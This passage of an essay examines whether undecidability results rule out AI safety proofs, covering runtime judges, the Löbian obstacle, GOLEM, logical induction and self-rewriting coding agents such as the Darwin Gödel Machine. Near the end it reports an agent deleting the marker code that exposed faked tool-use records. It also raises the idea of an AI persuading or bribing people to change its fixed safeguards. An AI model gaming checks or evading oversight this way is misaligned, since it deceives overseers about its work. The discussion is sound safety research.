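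Neither experiment would settle what an ideal mathematician with unlimited time could know. Settling that would require a principle about ideal knowledge that is not already in EAT or DTK and that people who think the mind is a machine would also accept. Nobody has found one, and Koellner gives reasons to think that changing the theory of truth will not help.

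## Must a safety proof work for every possible program?

Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no checker can take any program and always report correctly whether it will harm people. This does not by itself imply that nobody can prove a particular AI safe, because a method that fails on some programs can still work on others. People still make this inference. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), for example, argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any AI expressive enough for general intelligence will behave unpredictably. However, the programs that people can prove safe may not include any advanced AI.

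### Choosing a program that comes with a proof

By about 2010, a standard reply on internet forums was that people who build an AI write the program for a purpose, rather than being handed a random one and having to guess what it does. They have reasons to expect it to work, and they can turn those reasons into a proof that a machine checks. If nobody can find a proof for one design, they can choose another.

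CSER, the Cambridge research centre, made the same reply to Alfonseca and colleagues in February 2021. It gave the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then ends. It also compared programs with mathematical statements. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or refute every statement.

A program can be more useful than that and still have an easy proof. Suppose a hospital pump runs these three instructions:

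1. Ask another program, the adviser, for a dose.
2. If the answer is a number from 0 to 5, deliver that many units. Otherwise deliver nothing.
3. Go back to step 1.

The pump never delivers more than 5 units at a time, because only step 2 delivers anything, and it delivers either nothing or a number it has just checked is between 0 and 5. This proof assumes that the adviser can only send answers and cannot rewrite the three instructions. It covers infinitely many possible answers and a program that runs forever. It does not depend on how the adviser works, so the adviser may be a program whose behaviour nobody can predict. If the adviser never answers, the pump waits and delivers nothing.

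CSER also wrote that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. This may be true, but a short and clearly written program can be very hard to predict in practice. A program of a few lines can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Predicting whether it stops requires settling Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to do for more than 250 years when CSER wrote. Researchers who verify software assume that people mostly write programs they have reasons to trust, although nobody has an exact definition of such programs.

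Alfonseca and colleagues had tried to block the reply by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program as part of its work. CSER answered that engineers could build an AI that does not do this. People can in principle carry out any program with pencil and paper, but they choose their calculations for reasons, and CSER expected the same of a machine that deserved to be called superintelligent. It did not conclude that AI would be easy to predict, and it called the unintended consequences of complex programs a great potential source of risk.

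### Traits that depend on how a program works

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, the physicist Fox (2024) asked whether Rice's theorem, which covers only traits that depend on what a program computes, applies to safety and intelligence. He calls a trait "semantic" if any two programs that compute the same thing either both have it or both lack it. Any other trait is "syntactic". The number of states in a Turing machine is a syntactic trait, and a program can easily count them.

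Fox thinks that the traits people want from an AI are syntactic, meaning that they depend on how a program runs and not only on what it outputs. If ChatGPT had taken a year over each reply, people would have been less likely to call it intelligent, even if the replies were the same. An automated bus carrying twenty children may have less than a second to avoid driving off a cliff, so a program that always deliberates for too long is not moral. A program can also write a secret into its memory, erase it and then give a harmless answer. Anyone watching the memory learns the secret, so this program is less well contained than one that gives the same answer without writing the secret.

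If Fox is right about these traits, Rice's theorem does not show that they are undecidable. He presents the time limits on intelligence and morality as conjectures and concludes only that decidability remains an open question.

For one simple combination of traits it is possible to say more. Suppose a checker has to tell whether a program always answers within a reasonable time and never does harm. Take any program P whose halting is in question, and write a new program that does the following:

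1. Count the symbols in the input.
2. Run P for that many steps, with its own outputs switched off.
3. If P has stopped by then, do something harmful. Otherwise print "OK".

The new program always answers, and its running time grows only moderately with the length of the input. If P never stops, the new program is harmless on every input. If P stops after a million steps, the new program does harm whenever its input has a million symbols or more. By telling these two cases apart, the checker would solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. Fox is right that Rice's theorem does not cover this case, but Turing's theorem leads to the same conclusion.

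The construction needs inputs of unlimited length. If there is a longest possible input, as there is for any real machine with a limited life, only finitely many cases remain and a program can in principle check them all.

### Systems built from proven parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that no general checker exists, and propose building only machines that people can check. They assume someone has already written a "judge", a program that takes an input and the AI's output and reports whether the output is acceptable. They ask how to make sure the AI always satisfies the judge.

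Engineers can, as one method, start with a few components they have proved acceptable and a few ways of combining components that provably keep the result acceptable. Every system they build this way is also acceptable, and there are infinitely many such systems.

Another method is to check every input. A standard neural network passes numbers through a fixed series of layers, so it always finishes. If its input has L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and a program can run the network on each one and pass the output to the judge. This makes the question decidable, but checking every input is rarely practical. An input of 13 characters, at 8 bits each, has about 2 × 10³¹ possible values.

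Melo and colleagues prefer to run the judge while the AI is in use and replace any output it rejects, much like the small program Jilk had considered. This works like step 2 of the pump program, and the proof is just as short.

Melo and colleagues worry mainly about loops. A chatbot stops after a fixed number of words even if its model has not produced a stop signal, but an AI agent runs such a model repeatedly, and the whole process may never end. They therefore want every agent to have a limit on its total number of steps, or a mechanism that forces it into a final state. The journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025), adds that some developers deliberately lengthen a model's reasoning by inserting the word "Wait" where it would otherwise stop.

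The journal version also suggests giving the AI a goal in which the penalty for continuing keeps rising until it outweighs any possible reward. With such a goal, the enchanted broom in the story of the sorcerer's apprentice would stop fetching water before it flooded the house. Unlike a step counter outside the AI, this method works only if the AI pursues the goal its developers specified, and whether it does is the problem the paper set out to solve.

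Whether a program stops matters less than Melo and colleagues suggest. The three-step program built from P always stops, yet no checker can judge all programs of that kind. The pump may run forever, but it is easy to prove safe. Checking every case works because there are finitely many cases, and the filter works because the judge always finishes and nothing gets out without its approval.

### The quarrel about finite memory

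People sometimes reply that the halting problem has nothing to do with real AI, because real computers lack the unlimited tape of Turing's machines. John Clark, who had argued about Penrose on the Extropians list, encountered this reply more than once. Clark (1999), in *Objective morality*, imagined an AI ordered to find out, before doing anything else, whether morality is objective. If the answer is true but unprovable, the AI will search forever, and it may not be able to prove that the search is futile. He concluded that it would be unwise to hardwire an AI to work on any problem until it finds an answer.

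In December 2000 Dan Fabulich suggested to Clark that one should be able to work out what a machine with a finite tape will do. Clark answered with the example of a machine that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture. He wrote that people had tested the conjecture up to about a trillion, but it might still fail at a trillion and two.

The argument turned into a quarrel on SL4 in October 2009. Clark held that a mind with fixed goals would get trapped in endless loops. Powell (2009), in *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here*, replied with a published theorem that an observer can in principle detect any endless computation on a machine with finite memory. The method is simple:

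1. Count the possible states of the whole machine, including its processor and its memory. Call the number N.
2. Run the program and mark off each state that the machine enters.
3. If the program stops, the question is answered.
4. If the machine enters a state for the second time, the program will never stop. The same state always leads to the same next state, so the machine will go round the same circle forever.
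5. There are only N states, so the program must stop or repeat a state within N + 1 steps.

The method requires that nothing from outside, such as a message or a random number, affects the machine. Powell quotes Clark as arguing that limits which hold even with infinite memory must also hold for a real computer. Powell was right to reject this. A finite machine can do less than an infinite one, but that makes it easier for an observer with enough time to predict.

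Powell miscounted the states. He multiplied the number of processor states by the square of the number of bits in memory. But each added bit doubles the number of memory states, so b bits have 2ᵇ states, not b².

| Memory | b² | Actual number of memory states, 2ᵇ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 100 | 1,024 |
| 46 bits (less than 6 bytes) | 2,116 | About 70 trillion |
| 400 bits (50 bytes) | 160,000 | More than 10¹²⁰ |
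| 1 mebibyte (8,388,608 bits) | About 70 trillion | A number with more than 2.5 million digits |

The mistake matters because the people who proved the theorem had said that N is normally far too large for the method to be practical, and Powell disagreed. He proposed dividing a program into small functions, each with a few thousand machine instructions and a few mebibytes of memory. He thought this would leave "terabytes or less of possible states", which would fit on a drive that people could buy. If squaring the number of bits were correct, he would have been roughly right for a single mebibyte, which would have about 70 trillion states. A drive of about 9 terabytes has enough bits to mark off that many. But a program actually reaches that number of states with only 46 bits of memory. With 50 bytes, it has more states than Seth Lloyd's estimate of all the operations the universe has ever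 performed.

The method doesn't need to store past states, so a bigger drive would not help much. An observer can run two copies of the program, one at twice the speed of the other, and watch for both to be in the same state. This takes only about twice the memory, and it quickly catches a program that repeats a short loop. Time is still a problem, because a program that counts through every value of a 64-bit number, at a billion values a second, takes about 585 years to return to its starting point.

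Powell's idea of dividing a program into small parts is still a good one. If a function always starts from the same memory state and its input is two bytes long, it has only 65,536 cases, and a computer can test them all. For longer inputs, programmers can use a proof instead. For example, a loop that subtracts 1 from a positive whole number on each pass and stops at 0 must eventually stop, however large the number was at the start. This proof does not list any states, and it would also hold on a machine with infinite memory.

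Powell had the better argument on fixed goals. He wrote that an AI can have a separate process that detects a lack of progress and switches to something else, whether or not its goals are fixed. An AI can keep the same final goal permanently and still abandon a particular problem after an hour. Clark's 1999 warning was sound, but it applies to an AI ordered never to give up.

### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

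Gumbau Mezquita criticizes the proposal of Melo and colleagues, arguing that undecidability applies even to finite, halting machines. He accepts that a program can check one fixed finite machine by going through all the cases. But he thinks a useful guarantee would have to cover every finite machine, because an AI that modifies itself might turn into any of them.

He then applies a theorem that the Soviet mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with some relations between them, such as the squares of a chessboard and the relation "next to". Trakhtenbrot showed that no program can list all the statements of elementary logic that are true in every finite structure. The proof again uses the halting problem:

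1. If a program P stops, a finite grid can record its whole run, with a row for each moment and a column for each cell of memory.
2. Write a sentence that describes such a grid. It requires the first row to show P's starting position, each later row to follow from the one before by P's instructions, and some row to show that P has stopped.
3. If P stops, there is a finite structure in which the sentence is true. If P never stops, there is none.
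4. The negation of the sentence is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when P never stops.
5. Suppose a program could list all the statements that are true in every finite structure. To find out whether P stops, we could run P and wait for the negation to appear in the list. One of these two things would eventually happen, so we would have solved the halting problem.

The theorem is correct, but it does not refute the builders' reply. It rules out a single method that handles all statements about all finite structures, but individual statements of this kind can still have easy proofs. For example, it is easy to prove that every finite queue of people has a last person, and that the pump program never delivers more than 5 units at a time, whatever the size of the computer that runs it. Melo and colleagues had promised only to build some machines that they could certify, not to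 certify every finite machine. If hardware size is also capped, the number of machines is finite again.

Gumbau Mezquita makes a stronger argument about how long verification can take. Chess has a finite number of positions, which he puts at about 10⁴⁴, so a perfect strategy exists. A program could in principle find it by examining every position, but no computer could finish the search. Checking a single finite machine can be just as impractical in the worst case. He concludes that no verification method can be fast, always be right, and certify every safe system.

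Builders do not need to be able to certify every safe system. They can require a proof of safety for each action, an approach similar to that of the agents Fallenstein and Soares studied. Gumbau Mezquita notes that the AI then cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too long. How much less useful this would make the AI depends on the system and its work, and cannot be estimated from Trakhtenbrot's theorem or Rice's.

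### What the proof has to be about

The pump program has a flaw that its proof does not reveal. It never delivers more than 5 units at a time, but it may deliver 5 units every second until the patient dies. A programmer can add a daily limit and prove that the pump never exceeds it, but somebody first has to think of the danger and describe it exactly.

For an AI that can act in many ways, the description could be very long. A few days after Powell's message, Matt Mahoney estimated on SL4 that a definition of Friendly AI would take 10¹⁷ bits. He assumed it must cover what ten billion people want, and that each person knows roughly ten million bits that nobody else knows. He also thought a complete definition must specify who counts as a person, including hard cases such as embryos, coma patients and future mixtures of humans and software.

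His estimate applies to a guarantee that the AI will do what everybody wants. A guarantee that it will never send data to an outside computer needs a much shorter definition and might still prevent a disaster. But proving several narrow guarantees does not prove that the AI is safe, because it may do harm in a way that none of them covers.

Yudkowsky had pointed to microprocessors as evidence that engineers can prove complicated designs correct. Jilk replied that engineers know from earlier chips what a new chip is supposed to do, whereas nobody had yet built a general intelligence, so its specification would keep changing. He added that a chip's specification covers only its inputs and outputs and doesn't ensure that people will use the chip to develop good AI.

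A proof about the results of an AI's actions would also need the model of the world that Jilk thought was out of reach. He points out that even physics allows only limited prediction, for instance of how three bodies move under each other's gravity, and that models of human psychology are much worse. A proof about the AI's internal decisions avoids this problem but can be worthless. Jilk imagines an AI with an inner component whose only function is to output whether the AI will choose a good action. If the developers build the component to always output "good", they can easily prove that it does, but the proof gives no information about what the AI will do.

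### Programs that nobody wrote

The forum reply also assumes that the builders know why their program should work. This is mostly untrue of today's leading AI systems. Their developers write a training program that adjusts billions of numbers in a neural network until the network performs well. Nobody chose the individual numbers, so nobody has reasons for them that could be turned into a proof.

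Fox quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that "we would be toast" if we had to take a highly intelligent machine as given and work out how to control it. Russell thought that, fortunately, we don't have to do this, because people decide what to build. Fox is less sure, noting that the most accurate models tend to be the hardest to interpret. He fears that future machines may be as obscure to their makers as if they had come from outer space.

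A trained network is one particular program, so Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs about it. Verifiers for neural networks analyze the final weights, which does not require an explanation of why training produced them. A very small network shows how they work. It has two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and two internal units. The first unit computes x − y and the second computes y − x, and each replaces a negative result with 0. The output is the sum of the two units' values.

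1. Since x and y are between 0 and 1, both x − y and y − x are between −1 and 1.
2. After the replacement of negative results, each unit is between 0 and 1.
3. The output is therefore never more than 2.
4. To get a better bound, consider two cases. If x is at least y, the second unit is 0, so the output is at most 1. If y is greater than x, the first unit is 0, and the output is again at most 1.

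The first three steps are fast, but they give a loose bound because they ignore that the two units cannot both be large. Splitting into cases gives the exact answer, but each unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units may have as many as 2³⁰⁰. Verifiers combine the two techniques and split only where they have to. Melo and colleagues recommend a related method, which checks each region where the network follows a single linear formula instead of testing every input. The small network has just two such regions.

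A typical result of this kind is that no small change to the pixels of a certain image will alter the label the network gives it. The property is exact and concerns only the network's inputs and outputs. "Never helps anyone to commit a crime" is a different sort of property, which someone would have to express mathematically before a verifier could check it.

Melo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the usual safety methods for large language models come without provable guarantees. Developers train models on human ratings, or train them to criticise their own answers according to written principles. They also add filters that detect and block harmful text. Such a filter does the judge's job, but it has learned to do so from examples. Developers can prove that the system blocks everything the filter flags, but that doesn't prove that the filter flags everything harmful.

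Developers therefore rely on tests. In 2026 Gumbau Mezquita described current industry practice as close to a cycle in which developers certify a system with high statistical confidence, let it change, and certify it again. He proves that for any finite set of tests there is a system that passes all of them and fails on other inputs. Such a system is easy to construct because it can contain the right answers to the tests. He goes too far when he says that any verifier that finishes can examine only a limited part of a system's behaviour. A verifier that reads the program can cover untested inputs, as the four steps above do for every x and y between 0 and 1. But his result applies to developers who judge a model only by its answers.

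### What would settle the matter

Undecidability does not prevent a safety proof when a judge can recognise harms one action at a time. Suppose a judge sits between an AI and the world, where the AI cannot tamper with it. Suppose also that the judge always finishes, that it can tell from the record so far whether the next action is acceptable, and that an acceptable alternative is always available. The combined system then has a short proof of safety, like the pump, even if nobody can prove that the AI never proposes an unacceptable action. If it never does, the judge never intervenes, and the combined system does exactly what the AI would have done alone, apart from the delay.

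So every AI that is safe in this sense has a provably safe counterpart with the same abilities, except where the delay matters. The remaining dispute is whether people can write a good enough judge and whether it can run fast enough.

Engineers could test whether advanced AI can have meaningful safety proofs by building a capable AI with a machine-checked proof that it respects some exact limit, then inviting other people to make it cause serious harm without breaking that limit. If attackers kept failing and the AI remained useful, it would be hard to maintain that such proofs are impossible. To establish that they are impossible, someone would have to show that any check strict enough to prevent serious harm must also block most of the work people want an advanced AI to do. The theorems of Turing, Rice and Trakhtenbrot cannot show this by themselves, because they do not measure how useful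 the permitted programs are.

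## Does a self-improving machine need proofs about itself?

The Löbian obstacle is a serious problem only if a machine that rewrites itself needs something close to proof before each rewrite. The researchers who worked on the obstacle believed such a machine does, because it might rewrite itself many times on its way to superintelligence, and one mistake could change its goal for good. Critics pointed out that people revise their own thinking, and engineers revise their software, without proving that they can trust themselves. By 2026 several groups had built programs that rewrite their own code and rely on tests instead of proofs.

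### How small risks add up

Michael Wilson, research director of Bitphase AI, argued for proof in an email debate about the Singularity. He preferred a formal proof of Friendliness but considered a fallback, in which developers would prove some limits on an AI's behaviour, then calculate, partly from experiments, that it would probably stay Friendly within them. He thought such a calculation would be hard to extend to later versions of the AI, because even a modest uncertainty would soon make it useless if it compounded with each rewrite.

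If each rewrite has a 0.1% chance of corrupting the goal, the chance that the goal survives 1,000 independent rewrites is about 37% (0.999^1,000).

| Risk at each rewrite | Goal survives 10 rewrites | 1,000 rewrites | 1 billion rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 37% | Almost never |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.999% | 99.9% | Almost never |
| 1 in 100 billion | Almost always | Almost always | 99% |

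Fallenstein considered the case in the last column in MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute. She said that a risk below one in 100 billion per rewrite would be enough for a 99% chance of success, and that machine-checked proof was the only known way to become so confident. Experiments could not provide that confidence, she argued, because people would need to know what an early rewrite would lead to once the AI had spread through the solar system, and they could not simulate that without already having the AI's resources.

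She expected an AI to prove how its program behaves on an ideal computer, then use probabilities to allow for faulty hardware. She did not expect it to prove theorems about chairs or people. But a proof about the program does not protect against a badly chosen goal. If there is a 1% chance that the developers described the goal wrongly, the overall risk is at least 1%, even if every rewrite preserves their description.

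### Whether the risks are independent

The 37% figure assumes that the risk stays at 0.1% per rewrite however many have already gone well, which would be wrong if the danger came from one shared flaw. Suppose the only danger is a 0.1% chance that the program for checking rewrites contains a bug, which would corrupt the goal the first time the machine used the program. If the first rewrite goes well, the bug is absent and later rewrites are safe too. So the goal has a 99.9% chance of surviving all the rewrites, whether there are a thousand or a billion.

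Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student at Stanford, suggested using this kind of dependence deliberately. Muehlhauser quoted him as saying his first choice would be a martingale, a tool from probability theory, rather than mathematical logic. A gambler's money in a series of fair games is a simple martingale. If he starts with $1 and never borrows, his chance of reaching $1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long he plays. Similarly, if engineers could define a measure of danger that never rises on average from one rewrite to the next, they could limit the chance that it ever reaches a disastrous level.

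Fallenstein replied that this allows somewhat larger risks at some steps, but that most rewrites must still be extremely safe. She was right, because the chance that the goal ever fails is the sum of the chances that it first fails at each step. To keep that sum below 1% over a billion steps, the average chance per step must be below one in 100 billion, whether or not the steps are independent. Steinhardt's method could still help, because one argument about the whole process might limit the sum without a separate proof for each step. But someone would first have to find the right measure of danger and show that it behaves as required in machines nobody has designed yet.

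Compounding also matters less if later versions repair earlier mistakes. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) expresses this idea as a goal about how to revise goals. It relies on the contraction mapping theorem, which covers processes that bring any two starting points closer together at each step. For example, each revision might halve the distance between an AI's goals and a stable set of goals, then add a new error of at most one unit. An AI that starts at the stable set would then never drift more than two units away.

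Goertzel presents his mathematics as a sketch. His theorem relies on a contracting process, which ends at the same point wherever it starts, so the AI's final goals depend on the rules for revising them, not on the goals people first gave it. Designers would therefore have to make sure the process settles on goals they want. An AI with a badly corrupted goal might also not try to repair it.

### The exchange between Steinhardt and Fallenstein

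Steinhardt made a broader objection later in 2013, in the discussion of Muehlhauser's LessWrong post *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*. Muehlhauser had argued that theorists often miss advances for decades. One of his examples was Christiano's system that could describe its own probabilities, which appeared in 2013 although its ingredients dated back to at least the 1940s. Steinhardt thought MIRI had oversold this result because it had not thought concretely enough about the problem. He doubted that Löb's theorem would be an obstacle for a real AI, because people predict their own behaviour reasonably well without solving the problem it raises, and because software that analyses programs routinely proves facts about them even though the general task is undecidable.

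Fallenstein called the second example "pretty terrible". She explained that the Löbian obstacle has nothing to do with undecidability. An AI can get around undecidability by choosing a successor that it can analyse, but the obstacle can stop it from trusting even a successor that it has good reason to choose.

Steinhardt suggested requiring every proposed rewrite to come with a proof of its safety. Fallenstein answered that MIRI's work started from this idea. She asked him to imagine the millionth version, designed by a far more intelligent machine on principles its original makers had never heard of. Since the makers could not study that design, they would have to argue that each version builds only safe successors. The first version would need to make the same argument, which is where the Löbian obstacle arises.

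Another participant described a robot that bakes cakes in a box containing a button that kills a puppy. A safety module rejects any plan with a real chance of pressing the button. The module would not reject a plan to replace a slow sorting routine in the robot's code with a faster one. The robot can prove that the two routines give the same results without proving anything about its own reliability, so many useful rewrites avoid the obstacle. To replace the safety module with a more capable one, however, the robot needs some reason to trust the new module in cases the old one could not handle.

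Christiano agreed with Steinhardt that Muehlhauser had overstated the result, but thought Steinhardt had missed its purpose. No formal theory could yet express the thought "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", although people seem to reason this way. He thought this kind of reasoning was worth understanding whether or not future AIs would use proofs.

By the end, Steinhardt and Fallenstein had found their main disagreement. Steinhardt thought that some way of reasoning closer to human thought than to formal logic would probably be safe enough for an AI that rewrites itself. Fallenstein asked him to picture a simulation of his own brain making billions of small changes to itself. She expected it to end up with different values or stop working, unless it turned to formal proofs. In the interview, Muehlhauser had added that people's goals change even though they barely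 modify themselves. His own changed when he gave up fundamentalist Christianity, though his brain went on using the same basic learning methods.

The human example shows that people can plan usefully without proving themselves reliable, but no one has tested whether such planning would preserve a goal through a billion rewrites. Fallenstein did not establish that an AI would need anywhere near that many. If it needed only ten, a 0.1% risk of losing the goal at each rewrite would be tolerable.

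*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a later LessWrong post, proposes that an agent should assume its logic is sound and hold that belief outside the logic. It would then accept proofs from any other agent that uses the same logic. This describes how people treat proofs, but an agent that reasons from the extra belief meets the same limit as in the five-generation scheme, because it would need yet another belief to trust a successor that also holds the extra belief.

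### Contradictions and GOLEM

An AI that tolerates contradictions, as Goertzel suggested in 2004, would suffer less from a single error but would still face the Löbian obstacle. The proof of Löb's theorem does not use the rule that a contradiction implies everything, so the theorem still applies to a system that drops only that rule.

GOLEM, which Goertzel designed in 2010, deals with the problem by keeping some parts of the machine permanent. In Goertzel (2010), in *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent*, and the posts leading up to it, the design works as follows:

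1. An operating program controls what the AI does.
2. A searcher looks for better operating programs.
3. A predictor estimates what would happen if the AI ran each candidate.
4. A goal evaluator scores each possible outcome, including the future state of the AI itself.
5. A fixed program at the top installs the candidate with the best expected score. It also looks for better searchers and predictors.
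6. A fixed tester checks new predictors against records of the past.

A friend had told Goertzel that a self-modifying AI needed a traditional Chinese parent, who would watch from outside and keep reminding it of its original goals. The goal evaluator does this job. It scores candidates partly on whether they preserve the whole arrangement, so a candidate that would dismantle it should get a low score.

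GOLEM avoids the Löbian obstacle because it uses unchanging parts to estimate the results of its next operating program, and does not have to prove that the program reasons correctly. Goertzel conjectured that one could prove the design keeps its goals if the evaluator works properly and nobody tampers with the hardware, but he had only sketched weak theorems himself. *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014), the journal version, offers what its abstract calls an informal but careful argument.

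The design moves most of the difficulty into the evaluator. Goertzel wrote that preserving a precisely defined goal was probably not very hard under modest restrictions, and that the hard problem was keeping to the spirit of the goal as the world changed. The AI researcher Abram Demski asked whether an evaluator could do this without being an advanced AI itself. After their discussion, Goertzel let the searcher find faster programs that approximate the evaluator. The predictor is another weak point, because a good record on past events is limited evidence that it can predict what a machine with new abilities will do.

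By 2024 Goertzel doubted that fixed parts would work in AI at or above the human level. He expected the adaptable parts to find ways around the fixed ones, and thought the AI might persuade or bribe people to change them. The same doubt applies to GOLEM, which depends on the AI wanting to keep its fixed parts. If the evaluator gets that goal even slightly wrong, the AI may have a reason to remove them and the ability to do it.

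### Logical induction

MIRI also looked for something weaker than proof that would still let a machine trust its own later reasoning. In 2016 it told Open Philanthropy, a foundation reviewing its work, that assigning probabilities to logical statements was the simplest setting in which to study a reasoner that has not had time to work out everything its beliefs imply. That September, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI published *Logical Induction*, which describes a program that assigns these probabilities by simulating a market.

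1. The market sells shares in mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if its statement is true, so a price of 70 cents stands for a probability of 70%.
2. Each day, a theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements.
3. Simple, fast programs act as traders. They look for patterns in the prices and buy or sell shares.
4. The main program sets each day's prices so that no such trader can ever make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

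The last condition makes the prices sensible. Suppose a fast program can list statements that are all provable but have very long proofs. If the market kept pricing them at 80 cents, a trader could buy a share in each and profit every time. The prices of such statements must therefore approach $1, often long before the theorem prover reaches them. The prices also become calibrated in the long run, meaning roughly that about 80% of statements priced at 80 cents turn out to be true.

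Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that the program comes to trust its own future beliefs. If it assumes that it will price a statement above 90 cents on some later day, then under that assumption it prices the statement at about 90 cents or more today. Löb's theorem does not forbid this, because the program only expects its later beliefs to be reliable on average and never proves that they are all true. If it uses Peano arithmetic, it also becomes almost certain that no contradiction will turn up within any computable number of steps, but it never becomes fully certain that no contradiction exists at all.

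These guarantees hold only in the long run, and there is no general way to calculate how long that is. A program that could always tell when a price was close to its final value could also separate provable statements from refutable ones, halting every time. That would solve the undecidable problem Aaronson used to prove Rosser's theorem. The market is also far too slow to be practical, because it must handle an ever-growing collection of traders and find prices by brute-force search. The guarantees justify trusting the same program after it has run for longer, but a self-improving machine needs grounds for trusting a different program. It also needs to be right at the moment it makes an irreversible change. Logical induction therefore describes what reasonable self-trust could look like but doesn't provide a way to check rewrites.

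### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine was the first well-known practical system named after Schmidhuber's design that used language models to rewrite its own code by trial and error. It dropped proof altogether because, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, nobody can prove in practice whether most changes help. For example, an extra tool that might seem sure to improve an AI programmer may confuse a language model that has learned to work differently.

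The system begins with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a small Python program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The language model never changes. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent studies records of its own test results and proposes an improvement to its Python program.
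3. It makes the change, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. It enters the archive if it runs and has kept that ability, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to edit parts of files instead of overwriting them, and to make several attempts and choose the best. The improvements also worked with another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose SWE-bench score rose from 19% to 59.5%.

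Keeping weaker agents helped. Twice in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent, a change lowered the score, but later changes built on it and raised the score above any before. Schmidhuber's machine could have made such a change only after proving that it would eventually help. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, or always used the original agent to make the changes, the system improved less.

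The researchers ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, monitored the changes and reported no harmful behaviour. But a separate experiment showed how testing can fail. The language model sometimes faked a record of using a tool instead of using it. To detect this, they had the software add markers to records of real tool use, then searched the model's text for copies of the markers. They asked the system to reduce the faking and told it not to change the markers.

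One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by making real improvements. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two rewrites by deleting the code that added the markers, so the model had none to copy and its fakes went undetected. The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agents, and found this sort of cheating more common when they did not hide it. They caught the trick by reading the agent's change, which was possible because the change was short and the agent had not disguised it.

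If this experiment had used a Gödel machine with the score as its goal, the machine could have proved that deleting the markers was an improvement. A proof would have helped only if someone had correctly defined real tool use, and anyone who could do that could also have written a better test.

### Its successors

The original system chose agents mainly by their own scores, which may poorly predict how good their descendants will be. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, scores an agent by the performance of its whole line of descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this as an approximation to Schmidhuber's ideal. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Wang and colleagues proved that a system with access to the true value of this measure could, under reasonable assumptions, simulate a Gödel machine. But the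 true value depends on how descendants that do not exist yet will perform, which Schmidhuber's machine was supposed to establish by proof. In practice, the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates the value from the descendants it has already tested.

In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent learn from several of its attempts at once, or from an attempt at the same task by an agent from another lineage. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) gives scores of 56.7% for Wang and colleagues' system and 78.3% for Liu and colleagues' system on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks. The systems used different language models, so the scores do not show how much of the gain came from better methods of self-improvement.

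The Darwin Gödel Machine could not alter its procedure for deciding what agents should improve. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure part of the code an agent can edit. On the Polyglot programming benchmark, the new system improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as much as the original. It also improved at tasks other than programming. Its accuracy at predicting whether a conference would accept a paper rose from 0 to 71%, compared with 63% for an existing human-designed system. The first agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format.

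The agents also added a lasting memory and a way of tracking their own performance. These additions helped them improve at grading mathematics, which they had not worked on before, so they had become better at improving. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have shown improvement that speeds itself up without limit. In their main experiments, the language model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents all stayed fixed.

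These systems therefore avoid the Löbian obstacle much as GOLEM does. An agent can rewrite itself freely without having to justify trusting its successor, because the successor is judged by a test that the agent cannot rewrite. Their success shows that useful self-improvement is possible without proofs, but it is weaker evidence about Fallenstein's worry, which concerned a machine that makes vastly more rewrites and eventually becomes too capable for its original tests.

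### What would show that testing is not enough

Successful tests support only limited claims about rare failures. If researchers examined 80 independent rewrites and found no corrupted goal, they could be 95% confident only that the corruption rate was below about 3.7%. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million, they would need about three million rewrites without a failure. For one in 100 billion, they would need about 300 billion. If an AI must make a billion rewrites with no chance to repair a mistake, ordinary testing cannot show that it is safe.

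Researchers could find out whether real systems are in that position by running a self-improving program for thousands of generations and keeping a second set of tests that never influences which agents survive. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* mentions a system called AIDE² that keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation, but a test that decides which rewrites survive can still become a target. If agents kept improving on the tests used for selection while doing worse on the second set, and new tests and human inspection failed to stop this, testing would be becoming a less reliable check on what the agents were doing. If the two scores stayed close together while the agents became much more capable, the argument from compounding errors would look weaker.

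The strongest evidence against relying on tests would be an agent that passed every test available to its makers, then pursued a different goal once it had abilities that no test had covered. Even this would not show that proof was the answer. Someone would still have to produce a proof requirement that blocked the rewrite that led to the failure but allowed most of the useful ones.

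## How these arguments shaped the early study of AI risk

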